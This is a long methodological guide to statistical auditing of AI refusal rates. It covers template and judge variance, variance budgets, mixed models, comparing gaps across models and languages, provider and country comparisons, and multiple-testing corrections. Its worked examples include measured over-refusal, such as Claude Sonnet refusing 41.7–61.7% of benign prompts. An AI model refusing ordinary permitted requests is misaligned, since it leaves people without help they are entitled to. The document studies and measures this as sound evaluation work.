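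For a paired comparison of two models, human annotators should label both models' responses to the same prompts. The judge may then add little, because it has to predict where the models differ, not just how often each one refuses. In Li's comparison of two coding agents with 80 human-labelled tasks, adding the judge's labels narrowed the interval for the difference between the agents by only 5%.

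## How much does the wording of the prompt change the rate?

Changing the wording of the request, the template around it or the instructions to the judge can change the measured refusal rate. The wording of requests varies from item to item, so most of the variation it causes averages out in a large test, and the ordinary standard error already allows for it. The template is the same for every item, so if it happens to make a model more cautious, adding items doesn't remove the effect. The judge's instructions are also the same for every response, but people can label a sample of responses and use the labels to correct for the judge's errors. These labels can't correct for the template's effect, because they don't show what the model would have done under another template.

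The wording of a request can have a large effect. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each neutral passage fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences among ten prompts for the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variance, and the model, language, topic and their combinations accounted for the other 12%. The split was the same at temperature 0, so random word choice explains little of it. But the ten prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of the topic, so 88% overstates the effect of wording alone. Averaging over ten prompts divides their contribution by ten, from 88 to 8.8, which is less than the 12 for everything else. A refusal audit with hundreds of separately written requests already gets this benefit.

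### RefusalBench under other system prompts

Weidener and colleagues reran part of *RefusalBench* with four alternatives to its neutral system prompt. One was no system prompt at all. The others gave the model a researcher's role with a reminder about risk, described the setting as approved research, or told the model to refuse when in doubt. Five models answered 36 of the 141 prompts five times under each alternative. These are the shares of direct and indirect refusals:

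| Model | Original prompt | No system prompt | Researcher role | Research setting | Refuse if in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

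Across the four alternatives, the rates of the two Claude models varied by 5.6 and 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three models by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the Claude models are stable and the others are not. Most of the contrast comes from the last column, where the prompt tells the model to refuse when in doubt. Without that column, the range would be zero for Nova Pro and Mistral, about 11 points for DeepSeek R1 and unchanged for the Claude models. The instruction also sets a different policy rather than rewording a neutral prompt, so Nova Pro's rate of 86.7% shows mainly that the model follows such instructions.

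The ranking of providers changed with the system prompt, although the paper's main text says it stayed the same under every one. The supplement says, more accurately, that it stayed the same at the extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 always had or shared the highest rate, but under the instruction to refuse, Nova Pro rose from the bottom group to second place, 6 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance could easily explain that lead, since there were only 36 different prompts, but not Nova Pro's rise from 0%.

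The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Weidener and colleagues took it from the main test, and the rerun used a different set of judges because the original set was no longer available. The new judges may account for part of DeepSeek R1's rise from 0% to 15% without a system prompt. The change of judges matters little for Claude, because Anthropic's filter blocked most of the refused prompts before a judge was needed.

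The Claude models' refusal rates were stable partly because of a ceiling effect. Both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all five conditions, so only their rates on the 12 benign prompts could vary. Sonnet's rate on those prompts ranged from 41.7% to 61.7% and was highest when the system prompt described approved research. The paper says the confidence intervals for these two rates don't overlap, but its table gives overlapping intervals of 30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%. The 12 extra refusals could also have come from as few as three prompts, so the 20-point rise may be noise.

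The instruction to refuse provides better evidence of stability, because it left Sonnet's refusal rate on benign requests at exactly 41.7% when the rate could have risen by 58 points. Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter in front of the model determines most of these outcomes and is little affected by the system prompt. If so, the result applies to Anthropic's service for biology requests, not to Claude in general. Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5.1, with the production safeguards off, gave clearly different results with and without the claude.ai system prompt.

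### Does the model change, or only the score?

Much of the concern about wording comes from tests of accuracy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For refusals, the usual reference is SORRY-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that includes altered versions of its requests. Weidener and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect that system prompts matter. Messing also cites BrittleBench, a 2026 study in which changes that preserved a prompt's meaning altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

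Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The usual automatic scoring method for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. By that method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. With this change in scoring, the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the same four models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

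On mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent forms of an answer gave rankings as stable as those from a language model judge. People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, some answers were right and others wrong, but changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average.

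The same artefact can occur in refusal audits. If a template led a model to explain before declining, a keyword rule would detect fewer refusals even if the model refused just as often. In a real case of this kind, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse less often when instructed to refuse, because one judge mislabelled its responses.

Scoring can't explain everything, though, because the same judges labelled Nova Pro's responses under all four alternatives and its rate still went from 0% to 86.7%. A template doesn't usually change what a model knows about science, but it can change whether the model should answer. The results of Hua and colleagues therefore support checking the judge under each template, but are only weak evidence that refusal rates are equally stable.

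The null test is also useful for studying changes in wording. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, ran its original scoring prompts twice before varying their wording. On its most prompt-dependent scale, a paraphrase reversed the order of only one of the 15 pairs among six types of reviewer, a pair the original prompts had not clearly separated. Removing the worked examples from the instructions raised every reviewer's score on that scale. By analogy, an auditor can paraphrase a refusal judge's instructions fairly freely but should be wary of dropping its examples of partial refusals.

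### Why more items don't help

Suppose that many templates would be equally reasonable, and that a model's refusal rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the auditor uses V templates and N items, with one response to each item, the variance of the measured rate is about

σ²/V + p(1 − p)/N,

where σ is the standard deviation between templates. With one template, 500 items and a refusal rate of 80%, the two parts are 6² = 36 and 1.8² = 3.2, in squared percentage points. The standard error is √39.2, or 6.3 points. With 5,000 items it is still 6.0.

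The usual formula includes only the error from sampling items, so it gives a 95% interval of ±3.5 points for 500 items. That interval would contain the model's average rate over all reasonable templates only about 42% of the time. With 5,000 items, the interval would be narrower and would contain the average only 15% of the time. Messing also found in simulations that the coverage of ordinary intervals got worse as the number of items grew.

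If the auditor instead uses each of five templates for 100 of the 500 items, the number of responses stays the same, but the variance is 36/5 + 3.2 = 10.4 and the standard error falls to 3.2 points.

The auditor can use the results to estimate how much the refusal rate varies between templates. Suppose five templates, each with its own 100 items, give refusal rates of 74%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 91%. Their average is 81.2% and their standard deviation is 6.4 points. Some of that variation comes from which items each template happened to receive, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(6.4² − 3.9²), or about 5 points, due to the templates.

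The confidence interval requires no subtraction. The standard error of the average is 6.4/√5, or 2.9 points, which already includes variation from both the choice of templates and the sampling of responses. Five templates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval is ±7.9 points. Pooling the 500 responses and ignoring the templates would give ±3.4 points.

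### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing extends this calculation to the judge, in a method called total evaluation error. It borrows from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how far a test score depends on the examiner, the questions and the occasion. The model treats each label as a sum:

label = average + item + wording + temperature + judge + interactions + noise.

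An interaction is an effect that belongs to a combination. If one judge is strict about medical advice and another about weapons, their average strictness may be equal, but there is an interaction between item and judge. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the overall rate is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/NV + σ²(item × judge)/NM + σ²(wording × judge)/VM + σ²(noise)/NVMR,

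with N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats. Each part shrinks only with the quantities beneath it. Messing treats a judge's average strictness as a choice by the researcher, to be reported separately.

One demonstration uses 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Four models answered each prompt and, excluding three refusals, this gave 141 responses. Three judges each labelled every response as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five judging-prompt wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 labels, 94% of them "safe", and cost about $12.

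Wording made up about 4% of the variance of a single label, differences between items 18%, random noise 28% and the interaction between item and judge 43.9%. The judges agreed fairly well on the overall safe rate but not on which responses were unsafe. Messing concludes that evaluators should not spend money on better prompts.

The wording that varied here was that of the judge's instructions, so this result need not contradict the one in *RefusalBench*, even though it looks like the opposite. The 141 responses stayed fixed, so the data can't show how the four models would have behaved under another system prompt. The five wordings were also paraphrases by a language model, whereas the system prompts in *RefusalBench* asked for different behaviour. Messing regards the estimate for wording as a lower bound, because researchers would probably write more varied instructions. The labels were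 "safe" or "unsafe", so the percentages may not apply to refusals.

In another demonstration, Messing did vary the wording for the tested models, using 200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance of a single answer. At 80% accuracy, that still corresponds to a standard deviation between wordings of √(0.005 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 2.8 points, and extra questions don't reduce it. In the earlier example with a 6-point spread, templates account for about 2% of the variance of one response but 92% of the variance of the rate from 500 items.

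The percentages also depend on the scale and the judges. When Messing analysed the safety labels in log-odds, which suit rates near 100% better, the share for item and judge rose from 44% to 87%. In a smaller test with 24 responses, that share was 24% with the original judges and 61% with three of the strongest commercial models as judges. An auditor shouldn't apply these figures to another audit.

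### Dividing the budget

The projected effects of each remedy are more useful than the shares. For the safety data, the starting point is the full design with five wordings and three judges, which has a standard error of 1.4 points:

| Change to the design | Effect on the variance of the safe rate |
|---|---|
| Twice as many items | 38.7% lower |
| Five more repeats of each label | less than 0.1% lower |
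| One judge instead of three | 106% higher |

Doubling the number of items halves every part of the variance that is divided by N. A 38.7% fall in total variance therefore means that those parts make up about 77% of it. The other 23% would remain even with unlimited items, so the standard error could not fall below about 0.7 points.

Messing also compares the costs of different designs. Most evaluators would label the 141 responses once, with one judge and one wording. Using three judges and three wordings costs nine times as much and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full design costs 120 times as much and cuts it by only another 3%. An auditor can find out which case applies by running a pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, which takes 450 calls.

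Using several judges needn't take more labels than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns each judge an equal share of the responses. If one judge always scores half a point above the panel's average, the other judges' lower scores offset it. The paper tests this with five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that judges score from 1 to 10. With one judge and one response per question, differences in strictness between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's score.

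Zhu and colleagues then compared four ways to use five judge calls per question. In 51% of resampled tests, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's. The figure was 33% when each call went to a random judge, 27% when all five judges scored the same response and 20% when they took turns on five different responses. The study used the panel's own average as the standard, so it would miss an error that all five judges share. The gain from using several judges would probably be smaller for refusal labels, which leave less room for generosity than a ten-point scale.

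Templates can take turns in the same way. This table continues the example with an 80% refusal rate and a 6-point spread between templates. It assumes that a template moves all items alike and that 80% of the remaining variance is item noise:

| Design | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one template, five tries each | 500 | 7.0 points |
| 500 items, one template | 500 | 6.3 points |
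| 5,000 items, one template | 5,000 | 6.0 points |
| 100 items, each with all five templates | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 500 items, five templates taking turns | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 500 items, 20 templates taking turns | 500 | 2.2 points |

Rotating the templates, so that each item gets only one, gives the most precise overall rate. Sending each item with every template is less precise but shows which items change, so an auditor who suspects that a template affects only some topics may prefer it. When comparing models, the auditor should use the same template and judge for a given item across all models. Otherwise one model may get the stricter judge on the harder requests, and the comparison loses much of the benefit of pairing.

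Corrections for judge error can still be used with a rotating panel. People can label one random sample of the responses, and prediction-powered inference can then treat the whole panel as a single judge. Human labels usually cost far more than model calls, so in many audits templates are the cheapest thing to add.

### Mixed models

The calculations so far add and subtract percentages, which works badly near 0% and 100%. A generalised linear mixed model works with log-odds instead:

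log-odds of refusal = average + item effect + template effect.

A mixed-effects logistic regression combines the effects of things the auditor chose, such as the tested model, with the effects of things sampled at random, such as the items. A template effect of 0.5 on the log-odds scale raises a refusal rate of 80% to 87%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.4%. The regression can therefore represent the ceiling that Claude reached in *RefusalBench*, where a template had little room to raise the rate.

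Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They point out that two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says that in data from 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

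The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Some models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but gave more consistent answers to the same question on the first task. According to Messing's comparison of methods, the NIST approach has no term for prompt wording, so an auditor would have to add one.

The UK's AI Security Institute proposes a Bayesian version that estimates the tested models' performance together with the automatic judges' biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from the judge's own family of models. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which specifies which values are plausible before the data are collected. The prior helps when a group of responses contains only refusals, because the ordinary estimate of the log-odds is then infinite. Weidener and colleagues had to leave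 one type of task out of a regression for that reason. A prior also helps when there are few templates, because the ordinary method then often estimates the variance between them as exactly zero.

The two approaches use closely related equations and should give similar answers when there are many items and templates. For three templates and a judge of doubtful quality, the Bayesian version is more suitable, provided the auditor publishes the prior and shows how the result changes under a different one. With only one template, neither approach can separate the template effect from the average using the data, and any interval for other templates comes entirely from the prior.

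### Average, fix or report separately

Averaging scores across templates makes sense when the templates mean the same thing and the auditor has no reason to prefer one. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions when a wrong answer has serious consequences, uses three versions of each prompt and averages the scores. The average is easier to defend than the score from any single version, but three versions give only a rough idea of the spread, so the separate scores are worth publishing too.

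An auditor studying one product should use that product's own template throughout. The standard error then doesn't need to include variance between templates, because the auditor is estimating the refusal rate under that template alone. This also applies to tracking one product from month to month, as long as the operator's prompt stays the same. The auditor should choose the template before seeing any results.

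Templates that ask for different behaviour need separate refusal rates. In *RefusalBench*, Nova Pro's rate averages 21.7% over the four alternative system prompts, but it is about 0% under three of them and 87% under the fourth. An operator can act on the separate rates because they show that one instruction changes the model's behaviour almost completely.

A template changes the gap between two models' refusal rates only if it affects one model more than the other. If it raises both rates by 5 points, the gap stays the same, but uneven effects can be large. Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 had identical rates under three of the four alternative templates and differed by 51 points under the fourth.

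Models A and B from the paired example refused 90% and 84% of 200 prompts, a gap of 6 points with a standard error of 2.4. If the gap varies between reasonable templates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error for a claim about templates in general is √(2.4² + 4²), or 4.7 points, and the gap is no longer significant. If the same 200 prompts were split evenly among five templates, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and the gap would be on the border of significance.

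## Can a gap be called larger for one model or group than for another?

A refusal gap can be statistically significant for one model and not for another even when there is little evidence that the two gaps differ. Suppose model A's refusal rate is 8 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and model B's is 4 points lower, with a standard error of 3 points for each gap. A's gap is significant (p = 0.008) and B's is not (p = 0.18). The gaps differ by 4 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points and the p-value is 0.35. An auditor who looked only at the first two p-values might report, without good evidence, that only A treats the two languages differently.

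The difference between two models' gaps is noisier than either gap because it contains the chance errors of both. Detecting a difference half as large as the gap takes about eight times as many items as detecting the gap. If both models answered the same items, the auditor should subtract model B's gap from model A's on each item and compute the standard error from those differences, which accounts for any correlation between the models.

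The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in a blog post. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is clearly significant, but the difference between the two is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

Researchers often test an effect separately in two groups and wrongly treat one significant and one non-significant result as evidence that the effect differs between them. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed between the sexes. Only 24% of the articles backed the claim with a suitable test, and 55.5% made this mistake.

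The same caution applies to ranking gaps even when all of them are significant. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir lists Aya's gap of 78 points above Qwen's gap of 71. Assuming the two gaps are independent, the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −7 to 21 points, so the data don't establish which gap is larger.

### Points or odds

Even with unlimited data, the answer can depend on how the auditor measures the gap. The odds of refusal are the refusals divided by the non-refusals, so a refusal rate of 90% means odds of 9. Suppose two models both refuse less in Swahili:

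| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate in English | 98% | 70% |
| Refusal rate in Swahili | 90% | 55% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8 | 15 |
| Odds of refusal, English and Swahili | 49 and 9 | 2.3 and 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Increase in non-refusals | 5 times | 1.5 times |

Model D has the larger gap in percentage points, but model C has the larger gap in odds. More data would not resolve this disagreement. With 1,000 separate items per model and language, D's gap would be significantly larger in percentage points (p = 0.003) and C's would be significantly larger in odds (p = 0.0001).

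Some disagreement between scales is unavoidable. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, if two factors affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. If two models start from different refusal rates and have the same gap in percentage points, their gaps in odds will usually differ. The most important exception is a gap that changes direction between models. If one model refuses less in Swahili and the other refuses more, the two gaps have opposite signs on every scale.

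*Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of research on developmental disorders, recommends the additive scale for public health questions and a multiplicative scale for some questions about mechanism. A similar division works for refusals. An operator who wants to know how many more harmful requests will get through should use percentage points. For every 1,000 requests, switching to Swahili adds 80 non-refusals from C and 150 from D. A researcher who asks whether Swahili weakens two models' safety training equally may prefer odds, which allow for the models' different starting rates. That choice assumes that equal changes in a model's underlying tendency to refuse produce equal changes in log-odds, which refusal rates alone can't confirm. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates, so that readers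 can calculate the comparison on other scales.

### What ceilings and floors hide

When a model refuses every English prompt, its odds of refusal are infinite and the odds ratio is undefined. In *SomaliBench Eval* this happened with Llama and Gemma. Measured in percentage points, Gemma's gap of 40 is the smallest of the four models. But its true English refusal rate could be from about 96% to 100%, so its odds ratio could be 17 or anything higher. Qwen's odds ratio is 72 and Aya's is 93, so on this scale Gemma's gap could be smaller or larger than either of theirs.

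A floor effect can make a model's refusals look unaffected by language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared responses to neutral prompts in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. The paper calls the asymmetry specific to GPT-5.2, but this test couldn't show whether Gemini's refusals carry over to Swahili, because Gemini refused none of the English prompts.

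Small increases are also hard to detect near zero. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a prefix about a supreme court significantly raised the refusal rates of three small models in French and German, while Qwen 3 stayed near zero. Qwen's rate certainly rose by fewer points, but the data give much less evidence about whether its odds of refusal rose by a smaller factor. If its true rate had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the 1,000 prompts in each language would have produced about two refusals without the prefix and four with it.

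When refusal rates are close to 100%, a few responses can produce a large odds ratio. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate ranged only from 97.4% to 99.5%, but the odds of refusal differ about fivefold between those two rates. To compare gaps between models, an auditor should include borderline requests that each model refuses some of the time.

### How many models stand behind a claim about a provider?

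In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the other 14 in the analysis, after adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk. The Anthropic models' refusal rate was only about four times as high, at 79% compared with 18% for the others, averaged over the three risk levels.

Weidener and colleagues give two 95% intervals for the odds ratio. The first, from 14.6 to 30.3, treats the prompts as the independent units and suits a claim about how these 18 models would respond to other prompts of the same kind. The second, from 5.7 to 77.6, treats the models as the units and suits a claim about Anthropic's models in general. The researchers call this second interval the honest answer. It is 3.6 times as wide as the first on the logarithmic scale, and more prompts would barely narrow it.

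Even the wider interval may be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only six of 703 matched trials, and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall rate, so the four Anthropic models provide much less information than four unrelated ones would. Anthropic's result also looks much less unusual when companies are counted instead of models. Its models took four of the top five places among the 18, which would have a chance of about 1 in 600 if the models were ranked at random. Its average is second of 12 companies, behind Moonshot AI, and any given company would have a 1 in 6 chance of finishing first or second in a random ranking.

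These Anthropic models clearly refused more than most of the others, but with only one such company to study, we can't tell which of its many peculiarities is responsible. A single odds ratio also doesn't reflect how much the gap varies with risk. The unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the published rates, is about 5 on benign prompts and 68 on borderline ones, and it is infinite on dual-use prompts because the Anthropic models refused them all. In percentage points, however, the gap is slightly larger on borderline prompts (76.6) than on dual-use ones (74.8).

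### Comparing countries

If an auditor compares G₁ models from one country with G₂ from another, using N different prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference between the countries' average refusal rates is given by

SE² = [τ² + p(1 − p)/N] × (1/G₁ + 1/G₂),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates among models from one country. Suppose τ is 15 points, the average rate is 80% and each country has six models. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 8.8 points. With 20,000 prompts it is still 8.7.

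Weidener and colleagues compared ten US models with six Asian ones on benign prompts and found no significant difference in refusal (p = 0.39). The test was too weak to support the claim in their abstract that jurisdiction "does not predict refusal". They measured the difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where either extreme means that every model in one group refuses more than every model in the other. The 95% interval ran from −0.57 to 0.40, which is consistent with a substantial difference in either direction. Within the Asian group alone, models ranged from refusing almost everything (Kimi K2.6) to refusing almost nothing (DeepSeek V3.2).

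Only one of the 17 models, Mistral Large 3, was European, so the data can't show how much European models vary. A model picked at random would rank last 1 time in 17, or 5.9%, so a rank test could not have reached the 5% level even if Mistral Large 3 had ranked last. Weidener and colleagues rightly report its refusal rate only as a description.

A large enough difference between groups can show up even with few models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the other five at most 2.8%. If country labels were assigned to the models at random, the chance that the four labeled Chinese would have the four highest refusal rates would be 1 in 126. But the other five all derive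 from models made by OpenAI or Meta, and if the labels were assigned to companies instead of models, the chance would be 1 in 15.

Pan and Xu also compared gaps. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused much less and the gap between the two groups was smaller. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models simply refuse more of everything. Pan and Xu acknowledge that it doesn't prove regulation is the cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But it is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain its low rate.

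In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from the US and 12 from China. They asked each model for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and also sent control requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. The odds of refusing the power-related requests were 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models, but even with nearly 14,000 responses, the p-value was 0.067.

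The country gap was nevertheless significantly larger on the power-related requests than on the controls, by a factor of 1.9 in odds (p = 0.017). The difference between two gaps is noisier than either gap when their errors are independent, but here the same 24 models supplied both. A model that refuses a lot in general does so on both kinds of request, so much of that variation cancels when the researchers compare each model with itself.

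*PowerBench* also reports two effects of similar size, only one of which was statistically significant. With each step in the size of the affected party, from an individual to a group to a society, the odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.68 for requests to weaken someone and 1.62 for requests to gain power at nobody's expense. After adjustment for the number of tests, the p-values were 0.031 and 0.20 respectively. The second was probably higher because models refused only 3% of the requests to gain power. Martorell and colleagues made it a rule to test the difference directly whenever an effect appeared in one type of request and not in another.

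### When the pooled comparison points the other way

A pooled refusal rate can reverse a comparison if the two models receive different mixes of topics. This happens easily with logs of real traffic, or when a filter removes more prompts on one topic than on another. Suppose two models have these results:

| Topic | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 90 of 100 (90%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
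| Medicine | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both topics | 180 of 400 (45%) | 275 of 400 (69%) |

E refuses more often on each topic, yet F's pooled rate is 24 points higher because three quarters of its requests were about weapons. This is Simpson's paradox. If the auditor weights the topics equally for both models, the rates are 60% for E and 52.5% for F. E's rate is also higher under any other weights, as long as they are the same for both models.

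Using the same topic weights for every model can't settle their overall order when that order differs between topics, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 between the risk levels of *RefusalBench*. Their overall order would change if benign prompts made up more than about 51% of the set and the other two risk levels split the rest equally.

### The Oversight Board's audit

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares refusals of requests about different governments. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies on requests about ten jurisdictions. In five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or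 rarely enforce them.

For each jurisdiction, the Board asked about four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts, all in English, and repeated each five times. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for text that justified or satirised violence. The Board sent them from Australia with the cloud providers' safety filters off. Technical failures left it with 13,524 responses, which automatic classifiers labelled as refusals or compliance. On 390 responses that people had also labelled, the classifiers were right 97% of the time.

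| Request | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical material | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75 to 27.10) |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.64) |

The odds ratios come from mixed models with random effects for language model, jurisdiction and target. The raw percentages for critical material give an odds ratio of only about 3.2. The mixed model's figure is larger because it compares odds within the same language model, while the raw figure averages over language models with very different refusal rates. In the last row, the percentages and the odds ratio show differences in opposite directions, so one of them may be a misprint.

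The Board reports a significant gap for critical material and no significant gap for opinions. That alone would not show that the two gaps differ, but they almost certainly do. On the log-odds scale, the estimated gap is 2.16 for critical material and −0.13 for opinions, with standard errors of 0.58 and 0.36. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between the gaps is 3.4 times its standard error.

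The null result for violent material is harder to interpret because eight of the ten models refused at least 91% of those requests, so their rates had little room to differ. Grok 4 Fast, which refused less often, declined 89% of them for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones. It refused none of the requests for critical material, so we can't tell from those requests whether it treats governments differently.

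The gap for critical material also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for permissive jurisdictions and 59% for restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. Claude's gap is larger in percentage points (43 against 30), but Llama's is larger as an odds ratio, which is infinite because its rate for permissive jurisdictions is 0%. GPT-5.2 had almost no gap, with rates of 23% and 24%.

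For a claim about speech laws, the sample size is ten jurisdictions, no matter how many responses the Board collected. The five restrictive jurisdictions ranked first to fourth and sixth by refusal rate for critical material, and Taiwan ranked fifth. If the "restrictive" labels were assigned at random, a separation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur about 1.6% of the time. This result is reasonable evidence of an association, though the Board picked the jurisdictions deliberately and left out countries between the two groups.

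The comparison can't isolate the effect of the laws. Freedom House, which rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free", so the restrictive laws coincide with broader repression. Using a protest flyer is also more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, and a model might refuse for that reason. Some refusals by Gemini 3 Pro did cite laws against insulting the monarchy, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it refused.

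Something besides speech law seems to affect refusals, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. The Board's figures for some other models are inconsistent. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused such a request, but its table lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

The Board says it can't determine the causes, and that its small set of prompts was not meant to support firm conclusions about any one model. Its results also don't cover users inside the restrictive countries or requests in their languages. An audit that included free countries with strictly enforced insult laws, and repressive countries without them, could better separate the effects of the law and the regime.

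## How many differences in a large audit arise by chance?

Ten models form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. Comparing every pair in seven languages takes 315 tests, and adding three templates and five harm categories raises the total to 4,725. If all the models were identical, about 5% of these tests, or 236, would still give a significant result.

### Ten identical models

Suppose ten models all have a true refusal rate of 85%, and each answers its own random sample of 200 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten independent normal values are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the measured rates will typically span about 8 points, from roughly 81% to 89%.

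An unpaired test of the top model against the bottom one gives a p-value of about 0.03 for a gap of that size. That p-value would be correct if the auditor had picked the two models in advance. For the top and bottom of ten identical models, the chance of a significant gap is about 63%. If the 45 pairwise tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The 63% figure is lower because each model appears in nine pairs, so one unlucky sample can produce several false positives at once.

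To keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5%, the auditor would need to require a gap of about 11.3 points instead of the usual 7.0. Giving all the models the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. If the scores of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the typical spread falls to 5.5 points, but a paired test also detects smaller gaps, so the chance of at least one false positive is still about 63%.

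### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

To correct for the number of tests, the auditor first chooses a family, the set of tests over which to control the risk of a false finding. With m tests in the family, the three most common corrections work as follows:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05/(m − k + 1). It stops at the first one that is too large and treats that test and all later ones as non-significant. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, gives the procedure in this form.
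- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the last one that passes and accepts that result and all those before it, including any that missed their own threshold.

Suppose an auditor compares a model's English refusal rate with its rate in eight other languages:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
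| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.009 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
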